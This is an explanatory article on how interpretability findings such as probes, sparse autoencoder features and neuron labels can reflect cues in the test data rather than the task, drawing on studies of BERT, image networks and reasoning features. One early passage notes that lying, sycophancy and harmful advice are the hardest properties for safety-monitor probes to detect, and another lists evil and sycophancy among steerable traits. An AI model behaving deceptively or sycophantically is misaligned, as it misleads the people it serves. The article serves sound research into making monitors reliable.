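# When an interpretability finding reflects the test data and not the task

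## Explaining a task and explaining a corpus

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers usually run the network on a chosen set of inputs, record its internal activity and look for structure in it, such as a unit that responds to legal language or a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. Their findings hold for the network on those inputs, but whether they also explain how it performs the task in general depends on what else the inputs had in common. This has been a problem for several well-known findings.

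Ordinary classifiers have the same problem. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned all the weights of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to sort passages into two categories, X and Y. Every X passage was computer code in Spanish and every Y passage was prose in English, so "X means code" and "X means Spanish" both fit the data perfectly. The researchers then tested the model on the two combinations they had left out, and it put Spanish prose in X and English code in Y. It had learned to tell Spanish from English, so it would not work as a code detector.

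The winning rule is fairly predictable. The researchers ran the same contest between 37 properties of text, in 663 pairs, and gave each property a single strength score, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the winner of a left-out pair 92.4% of the time. Language ranked near the top, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice, the properties a safety monitor most needs to detect, ranked near the bottom.

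### Activations, probes, features and circuits

A network processes its input layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called *activations*. In a language model, each layer has one list of activations for every word or word fragment of the text.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the text. A linear probe for code, for example, computes a weighted sum of the activations and classifies the text as code if the sum passes a threshold. A *feature* is anything inside the network whose activity supposedly represents something, such as a neuron or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) that is more active on Spanish text.

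Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For a sentence about a café in Madrid, those features might be "Spanish", "coffee" and "place name". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a 2024 dictionary with around 34 million entries. Unlike a probe, which starts from labels that a person supplied, a sparse autoencoder uses no labels, so someone has to name its features afterwards, generally by looking at the texts that activate them most.

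A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out one task. For example, a few attention heads (components that move information from one word to another) might form the circuit with which a model continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers can test such a claim through *ablation*, removing the heads or replacing their activity with an average, then checking whether the model can still continue the phrase. *Steering* adds a direction to the model's activations. Adding a "Spanish" direction while the model answers an English question, for instance, may produce an answer in Spanish. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes steering as a way to induce a desired behaviour, and lists evil, sycophancy and hallucination among the traits that researchers have detected using such directions.

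The Spanish-code experiment also had a version with probes, and there a little algebra shows why the stronger property wins. Suppose that switching a passage from English to Spanish shifts its average activations by a vector *a*, and that switching from prose to code shifts them by *b*. In the training data both switches always happen together, so a linear probe ends up pointing roughly along *a* + *b*. Spanish prose lies (*a* − *b*)/2 away from the midpoint between the two classes, which gives it a score of

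(*a* − *b*) · (*a* + *b*) / 2 = (|*a*|² − |*b*|²) / 2.

This is positive whenever language moves the activations further than code does, and the probe then answers "Spanish code". Real activations follow the formula only approximately, but the size of the shift described the probes' choices well across the 37 properties. When the researchers named the intended property in the prompt, the fine-tuned classifier switched to distinguishing code from prose, but the probe did not.

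### Where an explanation agrees with the model

Here, *discovery set* means the inputs on which a researcher made a finding, and *cue* means a surface property that accompanies the concept in those inputs. In the example, the concept is code and the cue is Spanish. The two are *confounded*, meaning that they vary together, so the researcher cannot tell from the data which one a finding tracks.

An explanation *explains a corpus* if it matches the model on the discovery set but not on other instances of the task. It *explains a task* if it still matches the model on instances where the cues in the discovery set have changed or are missing. For example, a circuit for continuing repeated phrases explains a corpus if it reproduces the model's answers on one sentence template but fails on a rewording that the model handles.

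Every explanation is tied to some set of inputs, so explaining a task and explaining a corpus differ in degree. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise treats the object of an explanation as a network paired with a distribution of inputs, so changing the distribution changes what is being explained.

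*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) shows how large a shift in the inputs is enough to make a good explanation fail. Suppose the explanation's loss is within ε of the model's on the original inputs, but worse by δ in some rare region. Then a new distribution that puts a share (Δ + ε)/δ of its weight on that region makes the explanation worse than the model by at least Δ. For example, if the gap is 0.01 on the original data and 0.5 in the rare region, putting 22% of the weight on that region is enough to produce a gap of 0.1. No simplified explanation therefore holds under every shift, but a researcher can reasonably expect it to hold under shifts that don't change the task. Someone has to decide which shifts those are, and the decision is sometimes debatable. For instance, English code plainly belongs to the task of recognising code, but pseudocode on a whiteboard may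 not.

### Shortcuts, and why held-out data miss them

The idea predates its use in interpretability. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the name *shortcut learning* to a tendency of models themselves to learn decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under other conditions. An image classifier that recognises cows on grass can miss a cow on a beach. One pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to identify the hospital, in some cases from a metal token in the image, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

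The standard safeguard in machine learning is to measure performance on a randomly chosen part of the data that was held back from training. This catches memorisation but not shortcuts, and Geirhos and colleagues show why with a toy example in the same article. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the problem, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The held-out pictures came from the same generator and had the same regularities, so all three rules work on them too. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

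In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to judge strings of parentheses. Each of the million training strings either passed two tests, equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and correct nesting, or failed both. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings, but more data of the same kind, or a larger held-out set, would not have shown which rule each model had learned. On strings such as ")(", which balance in number but do not nest, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule, while a few one-layer models went by the first symbol.

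D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two cases in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In the first, the cue carries information that the intended features lack, so the model that scores best on the corpus has to use it. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. In the second, the cue and the concept predict the label equally well, and arbitrary details determine which one the model uses. They found that models identical except for their random seed could score the same on held-out data and still behave quite differently on tests designed to show which one a model relied on.

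All of this applies to explanations as well as models, because a probe is a trained classifier and a circuit is a selection fitted to data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) provides a natural parallel to the Spanish code. It describes probes that predict a language learner's proficiency from a language model's activations on the learner's writing. When tested on collections of learner texts other than those they were trained on, the probes lost 37.9% of their performance, and their average lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043 on an agreement scale with a maximum of 1. The paper attributes the drop to the probes relying on language and topic, which correlated with proficiency in the training corpora.

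### Three failures that look alike

When an interpretability finding turns out to follow a cue, there are three quite different things that may have happened.

The model may use the cue itself. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that language models associate a subject area with the grammatical pattern its questions usually follow. Asked the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?", a model still answered "France". In the paper's controlled experiment, though, models rarely gave the expected answer to scrambled sentences. Better evidence comes from swapping patterns between subject areas. After training on data with one pattern per area, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model completed 94% of facts in the usual pattern and 40% in a pattern borrowed from another area.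 Replacing key words with their antonyms while keeping the usual pattern barely changed the result (93%).

Larger models do something similar with pictures. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave four frontier models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. A researcher who traced how one of these models answers such questions might describe its workings correctly but learn little about the visual ability the benchmark is named for, because the model can often answer without using the image.

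In other cases, only the explanation uses the cue, and the model does not. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained a probe on the activations of an image classifier to detect a concept such as horses. They then collected pictures without a horse that the probe had mistaken for horse pictures, and used those mistakes as the positive examples for a second probe, which was never trained on a horse. Across horses and 147 other concepts, these second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concept, against 81% for normal probes and 50% for guessing. Because the first probe selected the mistakes, some of its information about horses could have leaked into the second, so the result does not quite mean that most of a normal probe's accuracy comes from fields and fences. But reaching 74% without a single real positive example shows that a probe's accuracy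 is weak evidence about what it detects.

The remaining possibility is that the measuring procedure itself creates the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon's brain. The paper's equivalent of the salmon is an untrained BERT language model with random weights. A simple probe on its activations from 300 film-review sentences still predicted sentiment better than chance. Interventions can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common methods often push activations into states that the network does not reach on its own. This is sometimes harmless, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) raises the concern that the altered state can activate a hidden pathway, producing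 the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model never normally uses.

A shortcut in the model and a shortcut in the explanation can look identical on the discovery set, where the probe is accurate, the circuit reproduces the answers, and steering works. To distinguish them, researchers can change the cue while keeping the concept fixed, then compare the model's behaviour with the explanation's output. If both change, the model relies on the cue and the explanation correctly reflects this. If only the explanation's output changes, the fault is in the explanation. If only the model's behaviour changes, the explanation has missed something the model uses. If neither changes, the explanation has passed the test for that cue only.

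An effect that the procedure creates may respond to edits in any of these ways, so it needs a different check. The researcher has to run the same procedure where there is nothing to find, as with the random BERT, or check that an intervention left the activations in their usual range.

The Spanish-code experiment contains two of the three cases. The fine-tuned classifier sorted by language, and an account of it that left language out would be wrong. The probe was applied to a base model that nobody had retrained and that could presumably still tell code from prose. A researcher who took that probe for the base model's "code direction" would have mislabelled it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, had described a related choice for methods that divide the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. When inputs are correlated, one way of assigning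 credit follows what the model computes and another follows the pattern in the data. They argued that either can be right, depending on the application. It is a mistake to assign credit by the pattern in the data and report the result as what the model computes, which is roughly what happens with a mislabelled probe.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend the same kind of test for interpretability in general. They argue that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour under controlled shifts that keep the supposed mechanism and break the competing shortcuts. Causal methods need this test too. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues found that the effect of ablating a component on training-type strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on the other strings.

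It is hard to make an edit that changes only the cue. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) had a language model rewrite texts to add or remove one property, then filtered the edits through two judge models, one of which was the model that had written them. Klein compared the edits that passed with placebo edits that only swapped in synonyms. When the property was negation, 12% to 22% of the edits that passed the filter still changed the opinion in the text, its intensity or a fact, or produced broken text. A small response to an edit may therefore come from a change in the concept rather than the cue.

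### Goodhart's law and the best-scoring probe

Researchers usually train a probe for each layer and setting, then report the best one. They may also search thousands of features for the one that most closely matches a concept. Selecting by score makes them more likely to end up with a cue, because of *Goodhart's law*.

The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about statistical regularities that break down once someone uses them for control. The familiar wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study it with a very simple model:

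measure = goal + error.

Someone who picks the candidate with the highest measure gets one with a high goal, a large positive error, or both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone and gets tall players, but not necessarily the best ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the case where goal and error are independent and normally distributed. The share of a candidate's lead over the average candidate that comes from the goal equals the goal's variance divided by the combined variance of goal and error. If the two vary equally, half of any lead is error.

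Under those assumptions, a higher measure still means a higher goal on average, so choosing the top scorer is just less beneficial than it looks. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the Goodhart effect *weak* when pushing the measure further stops helping, and *strong* when it does harm. The strong effect appears when large errors are common enough, that is, when the error has a heavier tail than the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. The results were essentially the same when both had thin tails, but with heavy-tailed errors they could construct a case where over-optimisation occurs.

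For a probe, the measure is accuracy on the discovery set, and the goal is to read the concept accurately when the cues are gone. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so extreme tails are not the main worry. Part of the gap between the two is sampling luck, which held-out data remove and larger samples shrink. The rest is the accuracy the probe gains from cues, which is the same in every sample from the same source.

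Suppose a cue agrees with the label on 95% of a corpus. A probe that reads only the cue scores 95%, while a probe that reads the concept scores 90%, regardless of the cue. A researcher who picks the probe with the higher score will pick the cue probe. On data with equal numbers of both labels and no relation between cue and label, the cue probe scores 50% and the concept probe still scores 90%. In terms of the formula, the cue probe's original measure of 95 was a goal of 50 plus an error of 45, and the concept probe's measure of 90 was a goal of 90 with no error.

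Holding out 1,000 examples would not have changed the choice. Sampling error on the five-point difference is then only a little over one point, so the larger the held-out set, the more confidently the researcher picks the wrong probe. What would have helped is to look separately at the 50 or so examples on which cue and label disagree. The cue reader gets every one of them wrong and the concept reader gets about 45 right. (With Spanish code and English prose there are no such examples, and the researcher has to make some.)

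Klein shows that detectors can perform equally well but differ in how much they respond to a cue that correlates with the concept. In a simple example, the concept and the cue are each either 0 or 1. One score equals the concept, and the other equals the concept plus a fraction of the cue. As long as the fraction is below 1, both scores rank every positive example above every negative one. Both therefore have a perfect AUROC (the chance that a detector ranks a random positive above a random negative), but only the second score changes with the cue. Klein found a similar pattern in detectors trained on the activations of two language models to tell biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses. Gender matched occupation in 90% of the training data. On one of the models, 65 detectors were statistically tied with the best, but changing only the subject's gender shifted these detectors'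 scores by 9% to 42% of the distance between the average surgeon and the average nurse.

Across Klein's four settings, the correlation between a detector's accuracy and its sensitivity to the cue ran from −0.61 to +0.38, so accuracy does not reliably predict sensitivity in either direction. Choosing detectors instead by their performance on examples where cue and concept disagree lowered the sensitivity wherever it had been high. For a detector of opinions about restaurant service, whose cue was the opinion about the food, sensitivity fell from 0.69 to 0.54 of the distance between the classes on one model and from 0.41 to 0.26 on the other. The average drop in AUROC was at most 0.012. Training on data in which cue and concept were unrelated removed most of the cue's effect in three settings, but less of it for the restaurant reviews.

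The same pressure affects automatic scores for explanations, which can rise without the explanations getting better, and any search for the neuron that best fits a concept. The classic example is a neuron in BERT whose apparent meaning changes with the dataset. Klein's remedy is limited because someone has to think of the cue and label the examples for it. That is easy with gender and occupation, and the experimenters who left Spanish out of their English code did so knowingly. But the people who photographed skin lesions with ink around them didn't realize they were adding a cue.

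## A BERT neuron that changes meaning with the dataset

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often run a large collection of inputs through the network and read the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, called its *top-activating examples*. If these are all about football, they call it a football neuron. The method had worked well on image networks, where researchers used it to find neurons for particular objects, and it takes little effort because they only have to read a handful of inputs. But *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) pointed out that it also encourages people to assume those few inputs represent the neuron's behaviour as a whole.

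A year later, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this assumption can fail badly. One of its examples was neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated this neuron most included "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" and two more about the meaning of songs. The neuron seemed to respond to song titles, or perhaps to that way of phrasing a question.

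The researchers then gave the same network passages from Wikipedia. The sentences that activated the neuron most were now about events and opened with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940, known as the Battle of Britain Day". In sentences from novels, the neuron responded most to characters taking out an object ("Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat"). Someone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

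### Neurons and random directions

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a marker to the start of every text, and they summarized each sentence by the 768 activations at that marker in the last layer. Each of these numbers counts as one neuron here.

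Annotators then read sets of ten sentences, each set from a single corpus, and noted any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, phrase or length. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron. Others were the top ten for a *random direction*, which is a weighted sum of all 768 neurons with random weights. The rest were ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not which kind of set it was.

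| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns in the top-ten sets were also stronger, covering about seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five in the random sets where annotators saw a pattern.

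Randomly weighted sums of neurons produced patterns just as often as individual neurons did, even though nothing in training singles out these random directions. A coherent top ten is therefore poor evidence that training has made an individual neuron a meaningful unit. Neurons may still have meanings, since even a random direction in a trained network picks up some of what the network has learned. A network with random weights would be a harsher control. The samples are also too small to rule out a modest difference between neurons and random directions.

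Across the four corpora, the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. This is a rough measure of how much a neuron's meaning changes, because annotators could find more than one pattern in a set of ten, and the researchers did not check how many patterns a neuron would show across repeated samples of a single corpus.

### Why every corpus shows a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the corpora, the way BERT arranges sentences, and the annotators.

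Each corpus covers a fairly narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four a sentence came from, using only BERT's activations. If each sentence is a point in activation space, the four corpora form separate clouds, and a neuron's top sentences in each corpus are the points farthest along one direction in that cloud. The top Quora sentences may therefore be unrelated to the top Wikipedia sentences.

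The top sentences from different corpora also often differed in how strongly they activated the neuron. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, even the tenth-ranked sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. A researcher who used only the second corpus would therefore have labeled the neuron based on sentences that activate it only moderately compared with the top sentences from the first.

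This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. The researchers attribute the patterns to clustering, because BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences. Sentences at the edge of a cloud tend to be neighbours, so they tend to share a subject, whatever the neuron does elsewhere. To test this, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. They scored the overlap between the two distributions from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 for the others. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not within either of the Wikipedia corpora. This is decent evidence that clustering contributes to the patterns, but such low scores give weaker support to the paper's conclusion that clustering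 is their primary cause.

A few odd sentences were also top sentences for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was a top sentence for 56 neurons. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions made up 48% of all top sentences. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed that 1%, and even the most unusual 10%.

Finally, people often see patterns even in random sets. At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they recorded, with one averaging 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

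### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A *global concept* has a direction that works everywhere. Starting from any sentence and moving that way, one finds more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A *dataset-level concept* also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies. Along the same direction in another corpus, mathematics may become no more common.
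- A *local concept* is just a cluster. Sentences about mathematics sit close together, but no direction leads steadily towards them.

An explanation based on a global concept may explain the task, but one based on a dataset-level concept explains only a corpus, in the sense used above. If the concept is local, it would be wrong even to say that the neuron measures how much of the concept is present.

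The researchers looked for directions of the first two kinds by counting tokens (words, word fragments and punctuation marks). They used the 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted each corpus by activation, split it into five equal groups and counted each token in each group. They called a neuron and token pair *monotonic* if the token became steadily more or less common from the lowest group to the highest. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose.

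Within a single corpus, between 22.7% and 29.6% of neuron-word pairs were monotonic, but only 1.9% were monotonic in all four corpora. Most relationships between neurons and words that a researcher could find in one corpus would therefore fail in at least one of the others.

Luck does not explain the remaining 1.9%. The paper gives a chance rate of 1.7%, but that rate is for one corpus. Five groups can come in 120 orders, and two of those (1.7%) are monotonic. The chance of getting a monotonic order in all four independent corpora is about one in 13 million. Luck alone should therefore have produced none among the roughly 700,000 pairs of neuron and word, but the researchers found about 13,000.

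Most of the pairs that were monotonic in all four corpora also had the same trend in all four. Of all pairs, 0.8% rose in every corpus and another 0.8% fell in every corpus. If the trends were unrelated across corpora, only one in eight of the monotonic pairs would be expected to match in this way. Some directions in BERT are therefore global, at least across these four corpora.

The global directions may not be very interesting, though. The words that most often passed in all four corpora were mainly grammatical, such as "can" (120 neurons) and "is" (99), although "god" also passed with 76. The test favors common words because their counts are less noisy, so it may have missed global directions for rarer subjects. Reading a direction's top ten sentences might not reveal those either, because if the direction combines ten global concepts, the sentences might contain one example of each and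 seem to have nothing in common.

### Whether the top ten are to blame

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) agree that the choice of dataset matters, but think the illusion also arose because Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the inputs that activated a neuron most.

Their argument comes from a general framework for scoring explanations. For every input in a dataset, they write down how active the neuron is and whether the proposed concept is present. Nearly all existing ways to evaluate an explanation then amount to different formulas for comparing the two lists. Checking whether the top-activating inputs contain the concept is equivalent to measuring *recall*:

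recall = inputs with both the concept and an active neuron / inputs with an active neuron.

Suppose a neuron is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "pet" has a perfect recall of 1, but so does "animal", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Recall ignores the animals that leave the neuron inactive. *Intersection over union* (IoU) includes them:

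IoU = inputs with both / inputs with either.

With three pets among six animals, "pet" still scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a test. They took the correct concept for a neuron, added its label to random inputs until the label was twice as common, and checked whether the score fell. Across neurons from several vision and language models, recall never fell, while IoU fell for 99.8% of neurons. A second test removed half the correct labels. Only five of the 18 scoring methods they examined passed both tests: IoU, the closely related F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

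This is a fair criticism of the label "song titles" for neuron 221. Suppose the neuron was active on 1,000 Quora questions, all about songs, but the corpus contained 5,000 questions about songs. The label would have a recall of 1 but an IoU of 0.2. A researcher could have rejected it without looking at Wikipedia.

However, it doesn't explain the change between corpora, because IoU also depends on the dataset. If Quora had only those 1,000 song questions, the label would get a perfect IoU on Quora, but it would still get 0 on novels if the neuron responded there to people emptying their pockets. A better formula can therefore rule out labels that are wrong for the corpus being tested, but not labels that are right for that corpus and wrong elsewhere.

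The word counts support the same conclusion. They used all the sentences in each corpus, from the least activating to the most, and the great majority of relationships still did not carry over. This suggests that looking beyond the top ten would have solved only part of the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test their diagnosis on BERT, so the word counts are the best evidence available on this model.

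The two diagnoses also overlap. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that when a feature responds to several things but mostly to one, descriptions based on top examples almost always recover only the dominant one. Which one dominates depends largely on what is among the top examples, and therefore on the dataset. The paper's remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations and group the samples by the circuit that produced them.

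### Image labels that change with the image set

A study of image networks provides a more direct test because it used IoU from the start. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a method called Network Dissection to label the neurons of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The method needs images in which people have marked the objects. It compares the areas that strongly activate a neuron with the areas marked as, say, "horse", and gives the neuron the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

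The researchers did this twice on the same network, with two standard collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that received a label from both, about half received very different ones (60 by the count in the main text, 69 in the appendix). Neuron 239 got a pool-table label with ADE20k and a horse label with Pascal. Neuron 257 changed from tents to buses, and neuron 384 from washing machines to bicycles. Other changes were harmless, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant".

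The labels may change because these neurons respond to several unrelated things and each dataset reveals a different one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the BERT result to this "subtle polysemanticity". If that is right, "song titles" and "sentences that open with a date" could both be correct but incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the idea for their network and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above the threshold for both of their labels, so most of the changes need a different explanation.

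Low scores are part of the explanation. Neuron 239 scored 0.069 for pool tables and 0.171 for horses, so neither label described it well, and a stricter threshold would have left many of these neurons without a label. The contents of the datasets also matter, because a method that picks the best available label can only choose from what the images contain. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible.

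Explanations of the network's decisions also changed with the dataset. When the researchers predicted the network's answers from the objects in each image, the main predictors of "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard in ADE20k, but a plaything and a road in Pascal. They also trained linear probes for 32 concepts on each dataset. The probes detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. However, the two directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). This is weaker evidence than the changed labels, because very different directions can classify equally well when many activations carry the same information.

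Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data, but the BERT results show that resemblance isn't always enough. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of novels, so all of the corpora except the Quora questions came from its training sources. Yet only about a third of the neuron-word pairs that were monotonic in the random Wikipedia sample were also monotonic in the novels. When training data are this varied, a sample from one part of them can be as misleading as an outside dataset.

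### Mixing corpora and resampling them

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several corpora to avoid this problem. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took their top examples from the Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing. They studied only neurons whose outgoing connections promote one particular word, and expected these to behave more consistently. Each of their 50 sets of top examples drew on at least two parts of the Pile, and usually four or more.

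They acknowledge that a neuron might still activate most strongly in only one kind of text. Judging by the BERT figures, this could happen often. In 62% of comparisons, the activation ranges of the two corpora's top ten examples didn't overlap, so the top ten of the combined corpus would all come from one of them. It is therefore safer to inspect the top examples from each source separately than to pool the sources and take the overall top ten.

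Newer methods still have this problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that scores for explanations of sparse autoencoder features were unreliable even when the test text changed from one general web collection to another. For most scores, though, drawing new examples from the same corpus disrupted them about as much.

Resampling a single dataset is a tempting alternative, because it needs no new data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask whether a neuron's label is consistent across datasets. They answer by drawing 100 new datasets at random from the original one, labelling the neuron on each, and reporting the set of labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 results. They also prove a limit on how far a measured score can be from the true one. For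 accuracy, with *n* inputs and *C* candidate labels, the error for every label is at most

√( ln(2*C*/δ) / 2*n* )

with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

With all 164,246 Quora questions, 1,000 candidate labels and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.6 percentage points. But the proof assumes that the inputs are a random sample from the population of interest, so the "true" score here is the score on Quora questions in general, and the bound doesn't apply to novels. The resampled datasets would also consist only of Quora questions, so the procedure could report "song titles" as a very stable label.

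## Sparse autoencoder features said to track reasoning

Sparse autoencoders should be less prone to this problem than single neurons, because they are designed to separate the unrelated things that one neuron responds to. Since 2025, several groups have used them to look for features more abstract than a topic or a phrase, and they report finding some that are active when a language model reasons.

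Language models usually solve hard problems better if they write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. To find features connected with chains of thought, researchers use *contrastive selection*. They run a model on step-by-step solutions and on other text, such as direct answers or ordinary web pages, and keep the features whose activity differs most between the two. But the two kinds of text also differ in wording. Chains of thought are full of "wait", "let's" and "first, I need to", so a feature that only detects "wait" can separate them from other text very well. Reasoning is confounded with its usual vocabulary, much as code is with Spanish in the first example.

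### Features that make a model reason

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) compared solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to think at length before answering, with ordinary written solutions to the same problems. From the words R1 used much more often, they chose ten that signal doubt, exploration or second thoughts. They then searched a smaller model trained to reason like R1 for features that were most active within a few tokens of those words. They reviewed the 200 top-scoring features by hand and judged that 46 reflected uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

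When they amplified one of these features, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, which is only four more correct answers out of 30. Another feature made the model's reasoning 14% to 21% longer and slightly raised its accuracy on all three benchmarks. The AIME gain was the best result from ten features, nine of which the researchers had picked for doing well in an earlier screening of all 46. In that screening, most features made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

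Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in an autoencoder trained on the model from before its reasoning training. They found no close counterparts. After they trained that autoencoder further on reasoning text, 4% of the features had one, and with both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% did. The features therefore seem to reflect something that reasoning training adds to a model. That could be reasoning itself or the habit of writing "wait" and "maybe", which the training also adds.

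He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They gave six models the same school maths problems with two different instructions, either to reason step by step or to answer directly without explanation. They looked for features whose activity differed between the two instructions as the model produced the first token of its answer, then tested the candidates by amplifying them one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, amplifying a single feature at the first token raised accuracy under the direct instruction from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% under the step-by-step instruction. Amplifying the same feature raised accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 50.8% to 61.6%.

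He and colleagues anticipated the objection about wording. They told the model to restate each problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without calculating anything, and the feature was less active than under the direct instruction. It was more active when they asked the model to think or solve carefully, without mentioning steps. When they suppressed 25 similar features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned step by step, its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its answers stayed about as long.

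This is good evidence that the Llama feature can start the model reasoning and doesn't just detect "First" and "Next". The evidence that it takes part in the reasoning is weaker. In one of the paper's examples, amplifying it changed the most likely first token from a number or a dollar sign to "Let". A model that has begun with "Let" will probably continue with a worked solution, and the average answer did grow from 17 to 83 tokens. The written steps could then explain the gain in accuracy. Without steering, the feature's activity correlated only weakly with which instruction the model had received (0.14), and almost not at all with whether its step-by-step answers were correct (−0.02). He and colleagues describe the feature as a sign of entering a reasoning mode, not of reasoning well.

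The suppression result is harder to explain this way, because the model kept writing long answers. However, suppressing 25 features throughout a calculation could disrupt it for many reasons. Suppressing 25 unrelated features just as strongly would show how much of the drop is specific to the original 25.

### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether contrastive selection finds features that track reasoning or features that track wording. They used Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder for one model but selected their own candidate features, so they did not test the ones described above.

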